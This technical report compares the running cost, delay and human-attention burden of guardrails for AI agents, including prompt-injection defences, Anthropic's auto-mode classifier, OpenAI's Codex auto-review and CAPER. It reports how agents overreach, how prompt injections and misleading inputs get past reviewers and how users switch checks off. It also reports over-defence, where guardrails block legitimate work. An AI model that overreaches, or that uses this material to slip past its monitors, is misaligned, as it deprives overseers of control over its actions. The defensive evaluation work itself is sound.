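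*Agent-Sentry* (2026) measures a similar design, in which two fast checks run on each action and a language model judges only the ones they can't settle. Each judgement takes 1.2 seconds and the average task has two actions to check, so using the model for every action would add 2.40 seconds per task. In the tests, only 3.1% of decisions went to the model, and the average added delay fell to 0.073 seconds per task. A team with more unusual tasks would probably need the model more often and save less time.

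Another way to save time is to check only the tool calls that change something. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on agents, tests a policy verifier that runs only on such calls. The verifier added an average of 0.91 model calls per conversation, and never more than six. The same guardrail would run fewer checks on an agent that mostly reads than on one that mostly writes.

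### When a guardrail seems to make the agent faster

Wang and colleagues measured the time and tokens used by eight defences on AgentPI, their own benchmark of context-dependent tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results relative to the undefended agent (100%), which used an average of 4,507 input tokens and 466 output tokens.

| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
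| Sandwiching | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Delimiters | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Instruction | 95% | 103% | 97% |
| Tool Filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| Melon | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

The first four defences only change the text the model reads, and their running times stayed within about 6% of the baseline. Adding a warning to a prompt is unlikely to make an agent 5% faster, so differences of this size are probably noise.

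Task Shield and Melon are much slower because they need more model calls. Task Shield uses a model to check whether each action serves the user's task, and Melon reruns the agent with the user's request masked to check whether it proposes the same action. Melon used more input tokens than Task Shield but took far less time. A model processes input tokens in parallel but generates output one token at a time, so Task Shield's longer output probably explains much of the difference.

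Progent appears to make the agent 21% faster, and Tool Filter 16% faster. Wang and colleagues attribute both speedups to early refusal, where the guardrail blocks something the agent needs and the agent gives up, ending the run sooner. With Progent, the agent completed less than 30% of the tasks. A low running time can therefore be a sign of over-defence.

Early refusal is consistent with the low completion rate, but it may not explain all the time saved. Runs that end early should also use fewer tokens, but Progent's token use rose slightly. Tool Filter can also save time by removing tools, which leaves the model with fewer descriptions to read at every step.

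A team can test for early refusal by comparing running times on only the tasks that the agent completed both with and without the guardrail. Any time saved by giving up early would drop out of this comparison, leaving only real gains in speed. These tasks will tend to be easier, so the comparison is better for finding the cause of a saving than for estimating its size.

### What an attack does to the baseline

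He et al. timed 11 defences, including their own AttriGuard, while the agent worked on AgentDojo tasks that contained an attack. Of the paper's measurements, only the times include helper models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, seconds per task | Gemini 2.5 Flash, input tokens | Llama 3.3 70B, seconds per task | Llama 3.3 70B, input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 11,924 | 14.23 | 22,770 |
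| PI Detector | 8.59 | 6,037 | 13.59 | 24,172 |
| PromptGuard | 10.08 | 10,460 | 13.04 | 23,807 |
| PIGuard | 6.66 | 4,088 | 11.76 | 23,598 |
| DataSentinel | 25.82 | 7,715 | 17.44 | 22,022 |
| PromptArmor | 21.05 | 6,441 | 17.68 | 19,013 |
| Melon | 16.55 | 11,187 | 29.45 | 41,800 |
| Sandwiching | 14.06 | 15,031 | 24.20 | 40,738 |
| Spotlighting | 12.56 | 14,046 | 14.73 | 23,926 |
| CaMeL | 165.47 | 126,572 | 105.44 | 89,720 |
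| IPIGuard | 102.91 | 43,862 | 51.51 | 74,029 |
| AttriGuard | 32.40 | 12,804 | 41.22 | 45,419 |

On Gemini, DataSentinel and PromptArmor both reduced the agent's input tokens by more than a third, but the task took about twice as long. The extra time came from a helper model whose work is not included in the token count.

He and colleagues warn that the attack inflates the undefended baseline. The inflation is probably larger on Gemini, where the attack succeeded in 33% of undefended runs, than on Llama, where it succeeded in 19%.

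Measuring token use only under attack can understate the overhead a defence adds in normal use. In Shi and colleagues' measurements for Tool-Guard, a defence called DRIFT used 4.1 times as many tokens as the undefended agent when there was no attack. Under attack, DRIFT used more tokens, but the ratio fell to 3.0 because the undefended agent's use rose by a larger proportion.

A defence's overhead can also vary greatly between models. CaMeL multiplied the agent's input tokens by 10.6 on Gemini and 3.9 on Llama. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, which used GPT-4o-mini, the factor was 2.1, including the guardrail's own tokens. This may be because some models need more attempts to write a working program, but the papers also ran CaMeL in different setups.

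### How much of the cost comes from the agent

A guardrail can add computation through its own model calls and by making the agent call its model more often. SARA, the defence in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, calls a model to work out what the user has authorised, to look for instructions in tool results and to review doubtful tool calls. When SARA rejects a tool call, the agent has to make more calls to its own model to find another way to continue. The paper measures these two sources of added computation separately, using GPT-4o-mini on tasks that contain attacks.

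| Tasks | Defence | Agent's input tokens | Guardrail's input tokens | Agent's model calls | Guardrail's model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 13,540 | — | 4.25 | — |
| AgentDojo | SARA | 17,010 | 8,850 | 4.87 | 2.42 |
| AgentDyn | None | 19,740 | — | 5.55 | — |
| AgentDyn | SARA | 25,750 | 17,860 | 6.55 | 4.91 |

Total input tokens rose to 1.91 times the baseline on AgentDojo and 2.21 times on AgentDyn. The agent accounted for 28% of the extra tokens on AgentDojo and 25% on AgentDyn, so a developer who counted only the guardrail's calls would miss at least a quarter of the increase. Both the agent and the guardrail added more tokens on AgentDyn's context-dependent tasks.

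Output tokens rose faster than input tokens, from 280 per task to 930 on AgentDojo and 1,280 on AgentDyn. Providers usually charge more for output tokens, so the bill rises by a larger factor than the input tokens do. If an output token cost four times as much as an input token, a plausible ratio assumed here for illustration, SARA would multiply the price of a task by 2.02 on AgentDojo and 2.34 on AgentDyn.

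A guardrail can also reduce the agent's own token use. With Melon, the agent's input on AgentDojo fell from 13,540 tokens to 9,620, while the guardrail used 8,470. Part of this reduction is good, because the agent did less work for attackers, but the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks, down from 56.0% to 48.6%.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports tokens and calls but no running times, on the grounds that delay depends heavily on the network and on how the provider schedules requests. Leaving out running times makes sense for comparing designs, but tokens are a poor guide to how long a user waits. On AgentDojo without attacks, Tool-Guard used 1.45 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. At each step it prompts the model twice for a next action, with a different group of tools each time, and then runs two checks on the chosen call.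 Some of these model calls have to wait for others, so the delays add up even when each call is short.

### Progent's overhead in three papers

Published estimates of Progent's overhead range from a 21% time saving to a fifteenfold increase in model calls. Some of this variation is due to how Progent works.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that compares each tool call with a list of permitted calls. The comparison uses fixed rules and no language model. The added delay and computation come from writing the list. A language model writes the first version from the user's request. After each tool call, the model decides whether the list might need to change and, if so, writes a new version. A separate program then tests whether the new list permits anything the old one did not.

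For a task with k tool calls, Progent makes up to 2k + 1 additional model calls. An undefended agent makes about k + 1, one for each tool call and one for the final answer. With four tool calls, the total rises from five model calls to at most 14, or 2.8 times as many. The ratio stays below three for any number of tool calls, as long as the guardrail doesn't cause the agent to take extra steps.

| Test | Model | Tasks | Progent's cost relative to no defence |
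|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | AgentPI, context-dependent | 0.79 times the time, 1.04 times the input tokens |
| Shi and colleagues (Tool-Guard) | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | 3.7 times the tokens, 1.1 times the time (no attack) |
| Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo, 24 tasks with attacks | About 15 times the model calls |

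The token count in the Tool-Guard paper is roughly as expected from the guardrail's design, but the running time is surprisingly low for so many calls. Many of those calls may need only a very short answer, such as a decision that the list doesn't need to change, though that probably doesn't fully explain the low running time.

Wang and colleagues found that Progent added almost no tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a model rewriting the list after every step. Their review says Progent's users write the policy before the agent starts. If Wang and colleagues tested a fixed policy, Progent would have needed no extra model calls. The policy would also have blocked many steps that a context-dependent task turns out to need, which is consistent with the early refusals. Alternatively, the model did write policies, and the runs that ended early saved about as many tokens as writing the policies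 used.

The fifteenfold increase is about five times what the design alone can account for. Narisetty and colleagues attribute it to writing the initial policy and updating it after tool calls, but retries probably contributed too. They used a small, seven-billion-parameter model as both the agent and the policy writer, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o for both in their main tests. A weak policy writer is more likely to leave out a call the task needs. When Progent blocks a call, it prompts the agent by default to try other tools or arguments, and each new attempt can trigger another round of updates. Narisetty and colleagues left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because the small model fell into extremely long loops on them.

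The three papers also measure different things. A model call that returns one word and a call that returns a long policy each count as one call, so making 15 times as many calls doesn't necessarily use 15 times as many tokens or take 15 times as long.

Anyone who reports Progent's overhead should therefore state which model writes the policies, whether updates are on, and how many times the agent may retry. The choice about updates matters most. Shi, He and colleagues found that the initial policy alone reduced ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, and adding updates reduced it to 1.0%. So a single model call per task provides most of the protection for tasks that an agent can plan in advance. On context-dependent tasks, however, turning updates off to save money would probably block much of the work.

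### Cost per completed task

Running costs are easiest to understand in money, and the amounts can be small. *PolicyGuard* reports that adding its verifier raised the total cost of 200 simulated airline conversations from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT 5.4, from $47.07 to $50.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from $18.48 to $19.86 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase was less than two cents per conversation for each model. Gemini had the smallest increase in cost but by far the largest increase in delay, 44.8 seconds, which would matter more than the added cost to an airline with customers waiting.

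These totals include failed runs, which cost money too. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for failures by dividing the expected cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. Applied to a batch of agent tasks, the formula is:

cost per completed task = total running cost / number of tasks finished correctly

Suppose an agent costs $0.50 per run and completes 80% of its tasks. A hundred runs cost $50 and produce 80 finished tasks, so each finished task costs $0.63. With a guardrail, a run costs $0.60 and the completion rate falls to 60%, so a hundred runs cost $60 and each finished task costs $1.00. The guardrail has raised the cost per run by 20% and the cost per finished task by 60%. Most of the increase in cost per finished task comes from lost work, since a finished task would have cost $0.75 if the guardrail had caused no failures. If a guardrail blocks every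 task, the cost per finished task is infinite, even if the guardrail itself costs little to run.

The same division works for time and tokens. The next table applies it to He and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the share of user tasks the agent completed under the same attack.

| Defence | Seconds per attempt | User tasks completed | Seconds per completed task | Agent's input tokens per completed task |
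|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 33.2% | 35 | 35,900 |
| PIGuard | 6.66 | 11.0% | 61 | 37,200 |
| AttriGuard | 32.40 | 52.8% | 61 | 24,200 |
| CaMeL | 165.47 | 42.2% | 392 | 300,100 |

PIGuard is the fastest defence per attempt and AttriGuard takes almost five times as long, but both take the same time per completed task. PIGuard cuts the agent's tokens per attempt by two-thirds, yet uses slightly more of them per completed task than no defence. AttriGuard's low token figure excludes the tokens used by its helper model. The attack also makes the undefended agent look worse than it would in ordinary use, so the ranking might change on traffic without attacks.

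Cost per completed task is an average over a batch, so it doesn't show what it would cost to retry one particular task until it succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* assumes that attempts are independent, so an agent with a 50% success rate would need two attempts on average. But a guardrail that wrongly blocks a task tends to block it again, and then retrying adds cost without finishing the task. Cost per completed task also leaves out the cost of handling unfinished tasks. If an employee has to make the payments that the agent couldn't, the employee's time may cost far more than the tokens.

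## Counting human attention: approval prompts and automated reviewers

Many agents stop before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. These approval prompts are guardrails too. They interrupt users and add waiting time, and they protect less as users tire of reading them. A comparison of compute use leaves out these drawbacks because the prompts use no tokens.

### Time per prompt

A team should record separately the time a prompt takes from the user and the time it leaves the agent idle. The user has to read the request, decide, and get back to other work. The agent does nothing until the answer arrives, which may take an hour if the user has gone to lunch. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this wait as a reason users of its coding agent can't start a large task and walk away.

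attention per task = prompts per task × (time to decide + time to resume other work)

waiting per task = prompts per task × average time until the user answers

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, a task of 100 actions produces about seven prompts. If the user needs 20 seconds to decide on each prompt and 40 seconds to return to other work, the task takes about seven minutes of attention. If the user takes five minutes on average to answer, the agent is also idle for about 35 minutes.

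An agent's logs can show how many approval prompts a user received and how long they took to answer each one. The response time includes any time the user was away as well as time spent reading, but a user who approves a long command within a second hasn't read it.

Logs of ordinary work can't show what share of dangerous requests users refuse, because such requests are rare and nobody has labelled them. The approval rate is a poor substitute. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but attentive users could have approval rates this high too.

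Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. The comparison is loose, though, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

### How users respond to frequent prompts

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

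Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Warning people may therefore achieve little, although the pattern could also arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Most developers said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% isn't an estimate for developers in general.

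Users also find ways to stop the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any Python program, were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. One setting permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

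Approval prompts don't protect users who have turned them off. If users refuse a share c of the dangerous requests they are prompted about, and switch prompts off in a share b of sessions, the guardrail stops only c × (1 − b) of all dangerous requests, assuming these are equally common in sessions with and without prompts. A team that tests prompts only on people who still receive them will overestimate the protection.

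### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, sends most risky requests to a classifier instead of to the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's current documentation, each action goes through a fixed order:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can allow an action, refuse it or demand a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let any program run.
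2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working, go ahead without a check. There are exceptions for some protected files and for the agent's first attempt to read outside that folder, which prompts the user.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the reason that the agent receives is, in most sessions, only the name of the rule that the action broke.

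Edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. This saves time, but it means the classifier's error rates don't cover damage from those edits.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If that verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's input processing.

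Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier. It also withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. The classifier does receive the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in a file. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

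When an action is blocked, the agent isn't supposed to reach the same result another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run, the agent carries on without the blocked action.

A user can overrule many blocks, but has to be specific. To allow a force-push, which overwrites a code repository's shared history, the user has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. Auto mode therefore replaces many quick clicks with a few decisions that need more thought. It also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which saves attention, but Claude may skip some questions the user would have wanted to answer.

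### Error rates in March 2026

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of tool calls.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Legitimate calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

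The second stage reduced the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also let more harmful actions through. Most people would accept that tradeoff for routine coding, where the first stage alone would interfere with one call in twelve. It is less attractive for an agent with access to a production database.

The 17% is the most relevant safety figure because it comes from real mistakes, but 52 cases give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused at the time or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage, which probably makes the 6.6% look better than it should.

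In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push. People could make the same mistake, but the user at least knows what they meant. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise skip all checks and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

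### People and the classifier on the same commands

Few users may review that carefully. Anthropic's August 2026 article reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who were hired through a research vendor and knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment with an agent that asked for permission. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

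The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and subtraction gives the numbers that both blocked and that neither blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

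Having these testers review every command the classifier allows would raise the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, but would have blocked about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot as well.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

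With a catch rate, a team can work out how much attention it spends for each dangerous request it stops:

attention per dangerous request stopped = attention per prompt / (share of prompts that are dangerous × share of those that users refuse)

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 13.6% of those, they answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous one they stop. At a minute per prompt, that takes more than 120 hours. If they refuse 5%, it takes more than 330 hours. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed share of dangerous prompts.

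The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the comparison is controlled, and a gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance. It's less certain how well the 13.6% describes developers at work. The testers were probably less careful because none of their own code or data was at stake, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. A developer protecting a company's only database might do much better, at least for the first few prompts.

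The test also suited the classifier. The vendor substituted commands that were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the tester's task. Real overreach often looks like a reasonable step towards what the user wants. On the real cases from March, the classifier caught 83%. The experiment didn't measure false blocks by either side. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and reported the results in an article explaining why it made that product the default.

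The article's other evidence is observational, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain it. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or higher) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

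The difference is in the expected direction, but the rates cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance because a blocked attempt triggers a flag, auto mode's rate would fall even if it prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The productivity claim has the same problem. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, but developers who already get more out of an agent may be quicker to turn it on.

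### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. In the usual setting, the agent can read files, edit its workspace and run local commands there without asking. It needs approval to use the network or change files outside the workspace. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those approval requests to a second agent instead of the user.

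In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 20 seconds per decision, the user would spend one minute on prompts instead of four hours, though the three remaining decisions are probably harder than most.

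OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewing agent that receives different evidence from Anthropic's. Besides the user's messages and the tool calls, it receives tool results and the main agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. It can therefore check where a job number or an address came from, but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

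After a denial, Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. A user can approve one exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks the request again and can still refuse it. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the remaining cases, a wrong denial takes up the user's time or leaves work unfinished.

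| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that auto-review approved | Internal OpenAI traffic | 99.1% |
| All actions that went ahead, including those in the sandbox | Internal OpenAI traffic | 99.93% |
| Overreaching actions denied | Synthetic cases | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections denied | Synthetic cases, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |

OpenAI measures usability by the share of user-approved requests that auto-review also approved. In a sample of internal work from March 2026, that share was 99.1%, so auto-review refused about 0.9%. If people approve requests without reading them, some of those refusals were correct. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the figure needs to be read alongside a safety test.

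The safety tests use synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. These tests are therefore closer to Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic leaks than to its 52 real mistakes. The injection result counts only attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the rate to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

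OpenAI's 0.9% and Anthropic's 0.4% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. OpenAI's rate applies only to requests that would leave the sandbox; as a share of all actions, it is 0.07%. Anthropic's rate is a share of tool calls, judged by a classifier that reviews many commands Codex would run in its sandbox without review. A fair comparison would give both products the same work and count how often each one stopped the user or the agent.

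### Tests by outside groups

Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran the same prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs didn't measure false blocks.

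These results are weaker evidence about the reviewers than they appear. With permission checks switched off, only two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access, so the protected setting prevented more than two-thirds of the successful attacks. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the test can't separate the sandbox's effect from the reviewer's.

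Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A stricter classifier may also block more legitimate work, but the August article gives no new false-positive rate. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March is for an older version of the classifier running on an older model.

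*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a weakness that neither human attention nor a better classifier would fully remove. Suppose an agent asks to run "make clean && make", which usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same request may remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another.

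Their system, CAPER, runs the command before asking for approval. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected and records the effects. A language model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested it on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding requests that can lead to harm, and on YoloFS-Ext, which they built. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false block.

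| Setup | Harm on SABER | Safe completion on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | — |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own agent | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because only the approval step differs. In that comparison, CAPER reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. The systems wrongly blocked four, two and one of the 102 twins, which is too few to rank them. The classifier probably didn't cause auto mode's low completion rate on SABER, since CAPER did little better inside Claude Code, and the run without approval used the researchers' own agent software.

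The results are consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment, because there the danger was visible in the command, while in YoloFS-Ext it is hidden. A person reading the prompts would presumably miss most of the hidden cases too. The researchers also ran auto mode with models from two other companies, GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the exact rates don't describe what Claude Code's customers get. They also designed YoloFS-Ext around the problem that CAPER solves.

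CAPER's most useful result for usability is that a report of a command's effects reduced both harm and the blocking of safe actions. Given the full conversation but no report, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, the same model blocked 1.0%, and harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer that can't tell what a command will do has to either block too many safe commands or allow too many harmful ones.

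The additional evidence takes little time or money. The median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. Model charges rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task. But the method works only for actions a computer can undo, which rules out payments and emails.

Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out because its reviewer doesn't check actions inside the workspace, where most of the harms in their benchmarks happen. An agent can delete the wrong file in its own workspace without requesting approval, so OpenAI's 90.3% on overreach isn't the share of all overreach that Codex would stop.

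### Who pays for the review, and who gets it by default

An automated reviewer replaces a person's time with tokens, which someone has to pay for. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and said it planned to do the same for other customers. According to its current documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards usage for Enterprise customers and for those who connect through its API or a cloud provider. Many of these customers' sessions may avoid the charge, because Anthropic's servers increasingly do the review as part of the agent's own requests.

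OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warned in May 2026 that automatic review in Codex could add to a customer's usage. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more of the month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had chosen. The customer asked whether the reviewer's turns counted towards paid usage, and only another user answered. One customer's report can't show what is typical, but a team can check its own dashboard for the same pattern.

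With fewer approval requests, an automated reviewer uses fewer tokens and a human reviewer is interrupted less often. OpenAI advises customers whose reviewer handles many routine actions to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs. OpenAI (2026) also describes internal rules that let common read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval. These rules have to be narrow, or they cause the same problem as the user who allowed every Python program.

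The two products now have different defaults. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists version 2.1.322 as current on 12 November. Runs with no user present still start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

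According to Codex's documentation from May 2026, approval requests go to the user unless the user or an administrator turns on auto-review. In August, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) described a new option for handing approvals to the reviewer, which suggests that customers still had to opt in. At the end of that month, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) listed the same default sandbox, which blocks network access and limits writing to the workspace and temporary files. A developer who keeps the default settings in both products will therefore answer few prompts in Claude Code but will still have to approve actions that take Codex outside its sandbox.

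## Estimating the work of setting up and maintaining a guardrail

An automated reviewer saves users from answering prompts, but someone still has to install it, write its rules and keep it working as the agent changes. This upkeep mostly takes engineers' time, and researchers have measured it less than any other cost. It's easier to estimate in five parts, each with something to count:

- First integration: hours to connect the guardrail, and hours per tool.
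- Writing rules: rules per domain, such as banking or travel, and hours per rule.
- Adapting to new tools: tools added or changed per month.
- Retesting: model changes per year, and test runs per change.
- Complaints and exceptions: disputed blocks per month, and minutes to settle each one.

Integration time depends mainly on the guardrail's design, since some of the defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed can be added without changing the agent and others require redesigning it.

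### How many rules a guardrail needs

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, counted the rules that one guardrail needed in each of AgentDojo's four domains. The guardrail keeps a record of what the agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden combinations. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga's procedure for writing the rules has four steps:

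1. Assign every tool to an action class, such as reading, writing or sending data outside.
2. List the outcomes to prevent, such as a data leak.
3. For each outcome, forbid a pair of action classes, or a longer sequence, that would produce it.
4. Check that every outcome on the list has a rule.

The last two columns show how many percentage points utility changed with the guardrail in place.

| Domain | Tools | Action classes | Pair rules | Sequence rules | Utility, approvals simulated | Utility, no approvals |
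|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 32 | 8 | 7 | 8 | −9.6 | −14.7 |
| Banking | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −10.0 | −18.8 |
| Travel | 28 | 7 | 3 | 4 | +0.2 | −4.0 |
| Slack | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −13.0 | −16.5 |

The four domains have 84 tools but only 35 rules. Travel has more than twice as many tools as banking but one fewer rule. This fits Muruaga's claim that the number of rules grows with the number of outcomes to prevent, not the number of tools.

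Someone still has to classify all 84 tools, and a small mistake can let many attacks through. In a test on the ASB benchmark, two kinds of tool were in the wrong class, so an existing rule failed to stop 60 of 400 attacks. On InjecAgent, removing one pair rule raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from zero to 39.9%. The check in step 4 won't catch every gap, because it covers only the outcomes that someone thought to list. The office rules had a perfect coverage score, yet four attacks deleted files because no rule forbade reading and deleting in the same session.

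All 949 test cases contained an attack. Utility under attack fell by 8.6 points when the experiment simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the guardrail denied them. The smaller loss depends on human attention, which the study doesn't count. Slack has the fewest rules but the largest loss with approvals, so a short rule list doesn't mean that few tasks will fail.

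Before the final runs, Muruaga fixed faulty code and rules that made normal work impossible. Any team installing such a guardrail would have to do the same debugging, but the paper doesn't report how many hours that took, or how long it took to write the rules.

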